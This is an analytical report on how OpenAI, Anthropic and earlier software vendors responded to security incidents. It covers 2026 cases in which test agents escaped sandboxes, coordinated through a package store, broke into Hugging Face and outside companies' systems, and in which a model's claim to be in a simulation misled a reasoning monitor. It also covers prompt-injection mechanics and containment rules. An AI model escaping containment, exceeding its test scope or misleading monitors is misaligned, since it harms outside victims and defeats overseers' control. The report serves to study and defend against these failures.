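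| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package store, after taking administrator control of it | Took the store offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known routes and resumed its cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | Found evidence of a link to Hugging Face, told the company and blocked the test completely |
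| 23–25 July | | Shut down the research model and related models |

Axios (2026) says in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had evidence close to a researcher's demonstration, produced inside their own network. They knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other systems, but they let the test continue. On the reading grid, they treated the risk as acceptable, although OpenAI does not use that word. OpenAI's response grew with the damage. An outage led to repairs and a two-day interruption. OpenAI stopped the test after a break-in to its own systems, and shut down a whole family of models after a victim was discovered outside the company.

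OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, a day before it found the link to Hugging Face, so harm to an outsider does not fully explain why it took the danger seriously. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's account suggests that the problem was at least partly that managers had not heard about the danger, rather than that they had dismissed it.

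### What OpenAI paused and what it changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when it announced these measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

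OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Judging by the dates, the break-in is the more likely cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. OpenAI concluded only on 6 August that it could not rule out the highest danger level for Astra, although earlier test results may already have worried its staff.

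OpenAI's lasting changes concern isolation, monitoring and the authority to stop a run. It now requires stronger isolation for model-written code and two separate layers of network controls, so that one compromised service should not open a path to the internet. Automated monitors examine agents' actions and available reasoning during training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

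This last rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June more directly than any new detector. Staff investigated an alarm that day and found no need to stop, whereas the new rule would require them to have a reason to continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, and METR did not investigate the company's planned repairs.

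METR's independence also had limits. It accepted no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for its experiments, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from what it explicitly notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

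### Anthropic went looking after OpenAI's incident

OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of past ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

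A real incident had no effect on Anthropic's conduct for about three months because nobody knew about it. A competitor's incident then gave Anthropic a reason to look. Counts of how vendors react to incidents can miss this kind of influence because they usually link each incident only to the company that caused it.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said its models had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. It also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

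The repair depends on the explanation. If the fault is a partner's open connection, the vendor can close it and check its partners more carefully. But if the model ignored signs that it was attacking real companies, closing the connection won't change the model's behaviour.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of its July explanation after finding a fourth incident, from January, and retesting the models with altered versions of the original records. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the behavior of one model, Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now called the incidents "serious" and attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the misconfiguration. It said it had inferred too much from the models' statements about their beliefs.

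The facts of the original three incidents had not changed between the two publications, but Anthropic had examined them for longer by the second. A vendor's first classification of an incident, issued within days to warn others quickly, is therefore weak evidence of its settled view. An explanation that blames the test setup deserves particular caution until somebody has tested the model's part in the incident.

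#### Pauses in July, reassigned staff in April

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company then paused tests of unreleased models by outside partners and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused.

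The tests resumed under new rules. A monitor now blocks any escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed, state which targets are allowed, watch each run live and confirm that every task has a solution. The last requirement fits OpenAI's experience with impossible tasks.

The same post describes a much larger shift of staff that the July incidents did not cause. In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers moved to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

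Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-equipped attackers, and its employees were using far more autonomous agents. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, after finding more faulty environments than its staff could repair. It flagged over 10% of the environments during the freeze. Anthropic made these expensive decisions before any incident had become public.

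They are the best evidence here that a vendor can act on its own assessment alone. But the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which published it while explaining a failure. The post does not describe a preset limit that forced the decision. Anthropic also admits that the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

### Limits set in advance

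OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks and sets limits for a few abilities that could lead to severe harm, including cybersecurity. At the High level, a model would help attackers expand the operations they can already carry out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that at the next level, Critical, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

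OpenAI acted on a suspicion about Astra, as a cautious company should when a wrong guess could do severe damage. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for the model. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Most of the known consequences came before then. By 18 August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. A significant number of Astra's training and testing runs were waiting to move to safer systems.

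The rating obliges OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it does not forbid a release, and OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". This complaint about the wording is fair, but a published limit still makes it harder for a vendor to ignore a bad result, because outsiders can ask why the vendor did not act.

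A limit of this kind also takes effect only after somebody has run the test. OpenAI's description of the July break-in, in which agents found unknown flaws and attacked well-defended systems on their own, closely resembles its definition of Critical. But OpenAI had never given that rating to the research model behind most of the break-in, since Astra was the first model to receive it. OpenAI was still measuring the research model's abilities when the model escaped. Vendors therefore need strong containment before they know whether a model requires it.

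#### A dangerous model is not the same as a gullible one

The Critical rating describes what a model could do to other people's systems, not how easily a stranger can take control of an agent that uses the model. Suppose one email assistant runs on a model rated Critical and obeys one hostile email in 1,000, while another runs on a much weaker model and obeys one in ten. The second is 100 times as likely to forward its user's private messages after a single attack, because forwarding mail it can already read takes no hacking skill.

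Both ratings matter when an attacker hijacks a very capable agent. In the usual calculation of risk as likelihood times impact, the capability rating mainly affects impact. A hijacked assistant based on the stronger model might go on to attack the employer's network. OpenAI's framework has a rule for that model's abilities, but the weaker assistant would not be rated Critical, however often strangers hijacked it.

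### Demonstrations, customers and regulators

Researchers' demonstrations have led vendors to change their products, but vendors usually close one attack route at a time. Microsoft closed the path that EchoLeak used, and Anthropic patched its GitHub tool after each of Meged's reports. Google went further by reversing an unsafe default in Gemini CLI. The published accounts of these cases include no reports of paused training or a delayed model. OpenAI's experience in July shows the weakness of such patches, because the agents found another way out within about two days after the package store was repaired.

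There is less evidence about the effect of regulators. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. New laws had evidently led the company to write down its rules. Two days earlier, its agents had used a flaw to reach the internet, and a month later its staff let the test continue. This shows that a published framework is poor evidence of how a company will respond to an alarm. The laws may still have had some effect, since the staff on call may have made the wrong decision under good rules.

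The effect of legal pressure on OpenAI after the break-in is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the incident itself. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI recognised its own agents four days later, it faced a victim, a criminal complaint and intense publicity at once.

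Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names customer demands as a reason for its pauses, and OpenAI stressed that the incident had not affected customers' data or its products. Customers may have more influence over how vendors treat ordinary product flaws, as the IBM interviews suggested.

### What companies tell investors before and after an incident

Investors also put pressure on vendors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements. If an incident makes a company take a risk more seriously, the risk might appear in its next filing.

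Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested this with 1,901 AI incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They sorted the incidents and passages from companies' filings into the same 24 types of risk. For each incident, they checked whether the company that provided or used the AI system had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next periodic filing. They also counted a direct report of the incident in one of the company's shorter current filings as disclosure after the incident.

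| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In 1,049 of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it added the risk after only 99 of them (9%). That figure may overstate the effect of incidents, because 63 of the 99 began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding many AI risks to their filings anyway. Companies that had already disclosed a risk seldom changed the text after an incident. Only 23 of all 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved.

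An incident alone therefore rarely changes what a company tells investors, much as vendors' disclosure policies lagged behind incidents. But filings have changed a great deal over time. The share of incidents whose type of risk was missing from filings both before and after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues connect the change with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and note that new European and US rules followed soon after, but they cannot separate their effects.

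The filings mostly describe harm to the company. For 245 (64%) of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, a group that includes security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This follows from the legal test, because a harm that costs the company nothing may not matter to an investor.

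Agent security has begun to appear in this record. In its January 2026 annual report, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Allmendinger and colleagues classed the passage as a hypothetical warning and say Meta added agents to its risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. On the reading grid, the public warning suggests a serious risk, but its hypothetical wording suggests a theoretical one.

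The study counts a company's general mention of security flaws as a match for any incident of that type, so the 44.5% is closer to an upper limit. Language models did most of the sorting, though their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How long the changes last, and which agents they cover

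Most of the pauses were short, but the new rules could last, and they require ongoing resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires, so a team that needs 1,000 processors to run its agents would need roughly 200 more to monitor them. That extra computing power will be harder to justify after a year of false alarms than in the month after a break-in.

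False alarms can undermine these rules. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use too long. Its assessment also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

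Training may help, but it has not removed the problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Anthropic models. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

Nearly all the changes concern agents that overreach during training and testing. Anthropic's rules for outside testers do not apply to customers who use its ordinary, safeguarded models. OpenAI argues that its products were already better protected. In early experiments, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems during the hacking test when OpenAI added the software and instructions from its products. This result is reassuring about overreach, but it does not show how the email assistant would respond to a stranger's hidden instructions.

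OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which could also help against hijacking. It lists messages between agents among the causes of the break-in, because agents that read the board abandoned their assigned goal. This is close to indirect prompt injection, except that another agent wrote the text. A model trained to resist manipulation in notes from unknown agents might also resist it in emails from unknown senders, but OpenAI has not published results for either case.

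In February, Anthropic declined to fix the calendar attack on Claude Desktop Extensions. Its August post covers tests, training, outside partners and the company's internal security. Anthropic announced no change to the extensions in that post, though it may have dealt with them separately.

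## Did earlier kinds of software go through the same stages?

People in computer security often say that new technologies go through the same stages. Researchers publish an attack, the vendor plays it down, a damaging incident proves the researchers right, and the industry then creates the rules it lacked. The reforms that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the summer of 2026, after their own agents had broken into real systems, seem to follow this pattern. This section examines how well the pattern fits the history of four earlier kinds of software: desktop and server programs, web applications, cloud services, and connected devices such as cameras.

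The table gives an early, well-known example of each step, since it is rarely possible to say which was the very first.

| Step | Desktop and server software | Web applications | Cloud services | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack | 1988, Morris worm | 1998, SQL injection | 2009, spying on a neighbouring customer | 2010, scan for factory passwords |
| Vendor's response | 1990s, "theoretical" | 1998, not a problem | 2009, unlike real conditions | 2016, users should have changed passwords |
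| Large incident | 2001–2003, worms | 2009, Heartland card theft | 2019, Capital One | 2016, Mirai |
| Shared identifiers or rankings | 1999, CVE | 2003, OWASP Top Ten | 2010, list of top threats | 2014, OWASP list for devices |
| Paid reporting | 1995, Netscape | 2010, Google | 2014, Microsoft | No clear start |
| Legal duty | 2026, EU | 2003, California (data breaches) | 2018, EU (incident reports) | 2020, California; 2024, UK; 2026, EU |

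In each column, a vendor first doubted the danger or blamed somebody else. The other stages fit less well, because shared identifiers or rankings existed before the large incident in all four columns, and so did a legal duty for web applications and cloud services. Incidents seem to have made vendors work harder, but they did not create most of the institutions.

### Desktop software and the "theoretical" flaw

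According to members of L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, a Microsoft spokesperson dismissed a flaw and the group responded by writing a working attack. L0pht used to display a remark it attributed to Microsoft, "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", above its own slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

The story behind the famous slogan is uncertain. Jericho (2017), in *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!*, pieced it together on Twitter some two decades later, but nobody could confirm which flaw Microsoft had dismissed. One member of the group dated the slogan to about 1995. Another, known as Mudge, linked it to an article in which Microsoft called the group's password tool, L0phtCrack, a theoretical risk. L0phtCrack dates from 1997, so the two accounts can't both be right.

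Similar stories were told about developers other than Microsoft. Mudge also published an attack on Sendmail, a program for delivering email, with a note that its author, Eric Allman, had told him in person that the version in question had no buffer overflows. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than fits there. The excess can overwrite neighbouring memory and make the computer run an attacker's commands. Only Mudge's account of the conversation is on record, but his attack showed that this version did have a buffer overflow.

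L0phtCrack made the danger easy for outsiders to understand. In *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, Lange (1997) reported L0pht's claim that the tool could recover user names and passwords from a Windows NT network and display them in readable form. L0pht then began negotiating with Microsoft and other companies, and agreed to give them a month's notice before publishing a flaw. According to *A disaster foretold*, seven L0pht members told the US Senate in 1998 that technology companies had no reason to care about security because they lost nothing when it failed.

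The first shared institution of this period was CVE, a list of security flaws that the non-profit organisation MITRE launched in 1999 with 321 entries. Each flaw had a number so that people using different security products could tell whether they were talking about the same one, but a listing did not oblige anyone to fix the flaw.

Worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, came next. In July 2001 Code Red infected about 359,000 servers in less than 14 hours. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes in January 2003, and Blaster followed that August. Microsoft had released patches for the flaws each worm used about a month before Code Red, six months before Slammer and less than a month before Blaster. It had therefore treated the individual flaws as serious, but the patches did not stop the worms because so many customers had not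 installed them.

After Code Red and another worm, Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised affected companies in September 2001 to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff, in the Trustworthy Computing memo, to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months and trained about 8,500 people. By comparison, Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers in April 2026. In 2004 Microsoft made a set of security steps, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for its main products. For example, developers had to consider likely attacks during design and pass a final security review before release.

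The worms were only part of the cause, since Slammer and Blaster came after the memo. Microsoft was also worried about its customers, whom Gartner had just advised to consider leaving. L0pht's complaint that vendors lost nothing by failing was no longer true.

### Web applications and a fix that took a decade to spread

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types. If the visitor enters `Smith`, the database looks up customers called Smith. If the visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer.

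Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forest Puppy, described this attack in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. He added, with some sarcasm, that Microsoft did not consider it a problem. Microsoft was partly right, because its database was carrying out the commands it received, and the fault lay with the websites that wrote those commands.

A parameterised query removes the fault. The website sends the command with a blank where the name should go, then sends the visitor's text separately. By the time the text arrives, the database has already interpreted the command, so nothing the visitor types can change it. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none.

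Programmers already had this method when Forristal wrote. Java, for example, supported it by 1997. But people were slow to adopt it, because old tutorials taught the unsafe way and some popular tools made the safe way awkward. OWASP, a web security non-profit, ranked injection sixth in its first Top Ten list of web risks in 2003 and moved it to first place only in 2010. By then, thieves had stolen about 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland and others in attacks that used SQL injection.

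SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He says a decade of compromises and leaks led to better defaults, and that websites now rarely have the flaw. That is fair for new websites, but the flaw has not gone away. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Although the flaw had a complete and easy remedy, attacks took 12 years from its first description to peak, and the MOVEit thefts happened 25 years after that description.

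### Cloud services and the customer's share

In 2009 researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and MIT rented servers from Amazon until one ran on the same physical machine as a chosen target. They could then detect traces of the target's activity. Amazon in effect called the attack theoretical, replying that the laboratory conditions did not match its real service and that an attack would be much harder in practice.

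Most of the known losses in cloud computing came from customers' own settings. Under what cloud companies call the shared responsibility model, the provider secures the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. If a customer makes a folder of private records public, a stranger can download them without bypassing any security. In 2013 the security company Rapid7 checked 12,328 of Amazon's storage folders, known as buckets, and found 1,951 (16%) open to the public. Some customers had intended that, but many had not.

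Amazon's storage buckets had always been private by default, so the division of responsibility was defensible in principle. But it gave Amazon little reason to ask why so many customers made the same mistake. Gartner predicted in 2019 that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. That figure is largely a result of how fault is defined, because when a setting is easy to get wrong, the mistake counts as the customer's error rather than the provider's poor design.

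The Capital One breach of 2019 exposed data on about 106 million people. The attacker sent a request to the bank's badly configured firewall, which ran on Amazon's cloud, and made it fetch credentials from an internal service that accepted the firewall's requests. Like a hijacked email assistant, the firewall was a confused deputy, a program that an attacker manipulates into misusing its access. Amazon said its service had worked as designed. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million.

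Amazon nevertheless changed the design, and within four months it offered customers a version of the internal service that is much harder to trick in this way. In 2018 it had introduced a master switch to block public access to buckets, and from April 2023 it turned the switch on for every new bucket. That was ten years after Rapid7's count. In the meantime, Amazon could truthfully say that customers were responsible for the risk, much as Anthropic said of its Desktop Extensions in 2026.

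Shared identifiers for flaws also took a long time to reach the cloud. Customers used CVEs to learn what to patch, so issuing one made little sense when the provider had already repaired its own servers. In June 2024 Microsoft began to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to do anything, which is why EchoLeak has a CVE number.

### Connected devices and the first product laws

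By 2010 researchers at Columbia University had scanned large parts of the internet and found more than 540,000 devices, such as home routers, that still had their factory passwords. Six years later the Mirai malware used a list of about 60 common factory logins to take over cameras, video recorders and routers, roughly 600,000 of them at its peak. Its operators flooded targets with traffic. In October 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

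Xiongmai, a Chinese company that made components for many of the cameras, recalled some products in the United States and blamed users for not changing the default passwords. But security researchers found that some of its devices had a second, built-in login that owners could not change, so the company was wrong to blame the users of those devices.

Most of Mirai's victims did not own the infected cameras, and the owners might never have noticed that anything was wrong. Neither the buyer nor the seller paid for the damage, so neither had much reason to pay for better security. This is a standard case for regulation, and legislators acted on it. California required reasonable security features in connected devices from 2020. The UK's product security regime for consumer devices has applied since 29 April 2024, according to Jones's *Cyber resilience reporting*. It bans factory passwords that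 are the same on every device or easy to guess, and requires manufacturers to say how long they will supply security updates and to publish a contact for reports of flaws. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao, Li and Woods studied, 96 fell short of this last requirement for device makers.

#### What the EU now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further because it covers software as well as devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, the final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe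 incident.

Manufacturers file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* explains that the duty extends to products already on the market and that national authorities enforce it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue. The Act's main requirements, including secure design and security support throughout a product's life, apply from 11 December 2027.

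Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that a manufacturer must assess every warning of a flaw at once, whether it comes from a customer, a researcher or the press. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the assessment shows with sufficient certainty that somebody is exploiting the flaw. In the terms of the reading grid, a "theoretical" risk becomes reportable only when a malicious actor uses it. A researcher's working demonstration is not enough. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak, so a flaw like it would probably not count as actively exploited.

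It is also uncertain which agents the Act covers. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that standalone cloud services generally fall outside it unless they contribute to a product's main function. A coding agent that people install on their computers looks like a product. An email assistant that exists only as a website may not be one, even if it does the same damage. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw face a further delay. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page said in late October 2026 that the organisations that look after open-source software would use the platform "once applicable".

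Overreach might be reportable, though. Penningtons Manches Cooper describes an incident under the law as an event that compromises, or could compromise, data or systems, with no mention of an attacker. An installed agent that deleted a customer's files without being told to might therefore cause a severe incident. This is an inference from the EU wording, and regulators may take a narrower view. Anthropic had complained to the US government that American definitions leave such cases out.

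Jones, who works for the security company Tanium, objects that the deadlines delay patches, because at many suppliers the engineers who write the 24-hour early warning are also repairing the flaw. Tanium has a commercial interest here, since it sells tools to customers who need protection until a patch arrives, but the problem is real for a vendor with three engineers. The warning requires only minimum information, which should limit the delay.

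Within weeks, a wave of attacks on 1 and 2 November tested the system. EU agencies then reminded manufacturers of their duty to report, as WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) describes. It is too early to know whether the duty makes vendors fix flaws sooner.

### What made vendors patch faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known test of L0pht's theory that publicity forces vendors to act. It combines records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors. CERT/CC normally gave a vendor 45 days before publishing a flaw, while people who posted elsewhere often gave no notice. The researchers could therefore compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public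 knew about them.

The researchers found that disclosure raised the rate at which vendors released patches at any given moment by 137%. This figure doesn't measure the share of flaws that vendors eventually fixed. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret, disclosure raises that chance to 2.37% and cuts the average wait from 100 days to about 42. In their data, immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They reported a similar effect in the 2010 journal version, with a patching rate nearly two and a half times as high.

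Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them. A trusted intermediary with contacts at the vendors therefore helped, in addition to publicity.

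These were not randomised experiments. Researchers may lose patience with a slow vendor and publish, which would hide part of the benefit of disclosure. They may also prefer to publish flaws that are easy to explain and fix, which would exaggerate the benefit. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, used the same team's data to plot how long vendors took to fix flaws from 2001 to 2003, and presented the raw curves as a challenge to the popular belief that public pressure speeds up fixes.

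Raw curves can mislead if the secret and public groups contain different mixes of flaws. Suppose vendors patch a severe flaw in 20 days if it is secret and 10 if it is public, and a minor flaw in 80 days if secret and 60 if public. If 90% of the secret flaws are severe but only 20% of the public ones are, the average is 26 days for secret flaws (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80) and 50 days for public ones (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60). Disclosure would then appear to slow vendors down, even though it speeds up patches for both severe and minor flaws. A model that accounts for severity, as Arora and colleagues' does, is better evidence than the curves alone, although it can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

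Later research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute seems to contradict the finding, but both studies can be right. Kenna and Cyentia analysed 473 flaws with known attacks and concluded that publishing attack code before a patch exists gives criminals a head start and does not create urgency to fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. They looked at the security of corporate networks, where much of the delay comes from customers who are slow to install patches, while Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors released patches. Telling a vendor's customers that a flaw exists also does less harm than giving everybody a working attack.

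Investors may add to the pressure. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when somebody announced a flaw in its products, and by more if no patch was available. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million, far more than most patches cost. The effect may be smaller now that large vendors announce dozens of flaws every month and investors expect them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when most of the published disputes over their agents took place.

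The evidence supports a modest version of L0pht's theory. About 20 years ago, publicity sped up the repair of individual flaws in installed software. None of these studies measured whether publicity also leads vendors to redesign a product, which is what researchers such as Elad Meged now want from the makers of coding agents.

### Agents on the same path

Prompt injection has gone through several of the same stages. Willison named the attack in September 2022, Google and Microsoft were adding AI flaws to their reporting rules by 2023, EchoLeak received a CVE in 2025, and the EU's reporting duty began to cover at least some agents in 2026. Piao and colleagues recall that an early report also got little response. Researchers had reported that invisible characters in text could be used to attack several commercial language systems, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

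Some people already use the pattern to predict what will happen with AI agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns of a "predictable failure mode" in which either excessive caution stalls the adoption of agents, or adoption runs ahead until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed SQL injection if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

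The parallel with earlier software is weakest at the stage of a large incident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 changed how OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests, but it came from an agent overreaching during a test, not from a stranger hijacking a customer's agent. It therefore doesn't count as the large incident for prompt injection.

#### Why there may be no parameterised query

In 2023 the NCSC said prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the ...", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix.

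David C argues that a database treats commands and data differently, and that a parameterised query enforces this difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because everything reaches it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, which makes an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out. He therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

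A second difference would remain even if a model could tell instructions from data. A customer's name never needs to act as a database command, so a parameterised query blocks nothing the website needs. But the user of an email assistant often wants it to act on what a message says. "Please send me the March invoice" is data from a stranger and also an instruction that the user may be happy for the assistant to follow. A rule against following any instruction in incoming text would block this request along with a similar one for the user's bank statements. To allow only the first, somebody has to decide which requests are acceptable.

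The closest equivalent to a parameterised query works outside the model. David C cites research at Google and ETH Zurich that led to CaMeL, a design in which ordinary software sets the agent's steps before the agent reads any hostile text. He also likes a simpler rule that came out of a discussion involving Willison: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the user's files than the stranger has. Both ideas firmly protect some tasks, but they make agents less useful. That is a bigger drawback than parameterised queries had, and if vendors adopt the ideas slowly, it will be part of the reason.

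Buffer overflows may be a better precedent than SQL injection. They too arise when a machine treats data as instructions, and programs in older languages such as C had no easy remedy short of being rewritten. The Morris worm exploited a buffer overflow in 1988. In 2019 Microsoft still attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year to memory errors, which include buffer overflows. Vendors responded by making such flaws harder to exploit and by isolating the programs most likely to contain them. The Chromium guideline that inspired Meta's Rule of Two came from this work. If agents follow this precedent, prompt injection will become harder and less damaging over decades but will not disappear.

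#### Less predictable, faster, and with the institutions in place

Fixes are also harder to verify in agents than in earlier software. Hayum and colleagues point out that in traditional software, an engineer can trace a failure to particular lines of code, change them and test that the change works. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run and depends on billions of numbers in a model, so even retraining may not fix the problem in other situations. A compromised agent may also leave little trace beyond a slightly wrong answer.

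This is true of the model but less true of the software around it. The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI that scored 10.0 was an automatic decision to trust a folder, which engineers could find, reverse and test as they would in any other software. Many of the repairs vendors have announced so far are of this kind. Experience with earlier software still applies to much of an agent, but not to the model, which a hostile email can mislead.

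Adoption is also faster. SQL injection took about 12 years to go from its first description to its peak, and websites had that long to become valuable targets. OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026 and, according to Hayum and colleagues, quickly became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. Defences have less time to become defaults when millions of people install a product before anyone has settled on safe settings. But a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can repair it for everyone within hours, which Microsoft could not do for the owners of unpatched servers in 2001.

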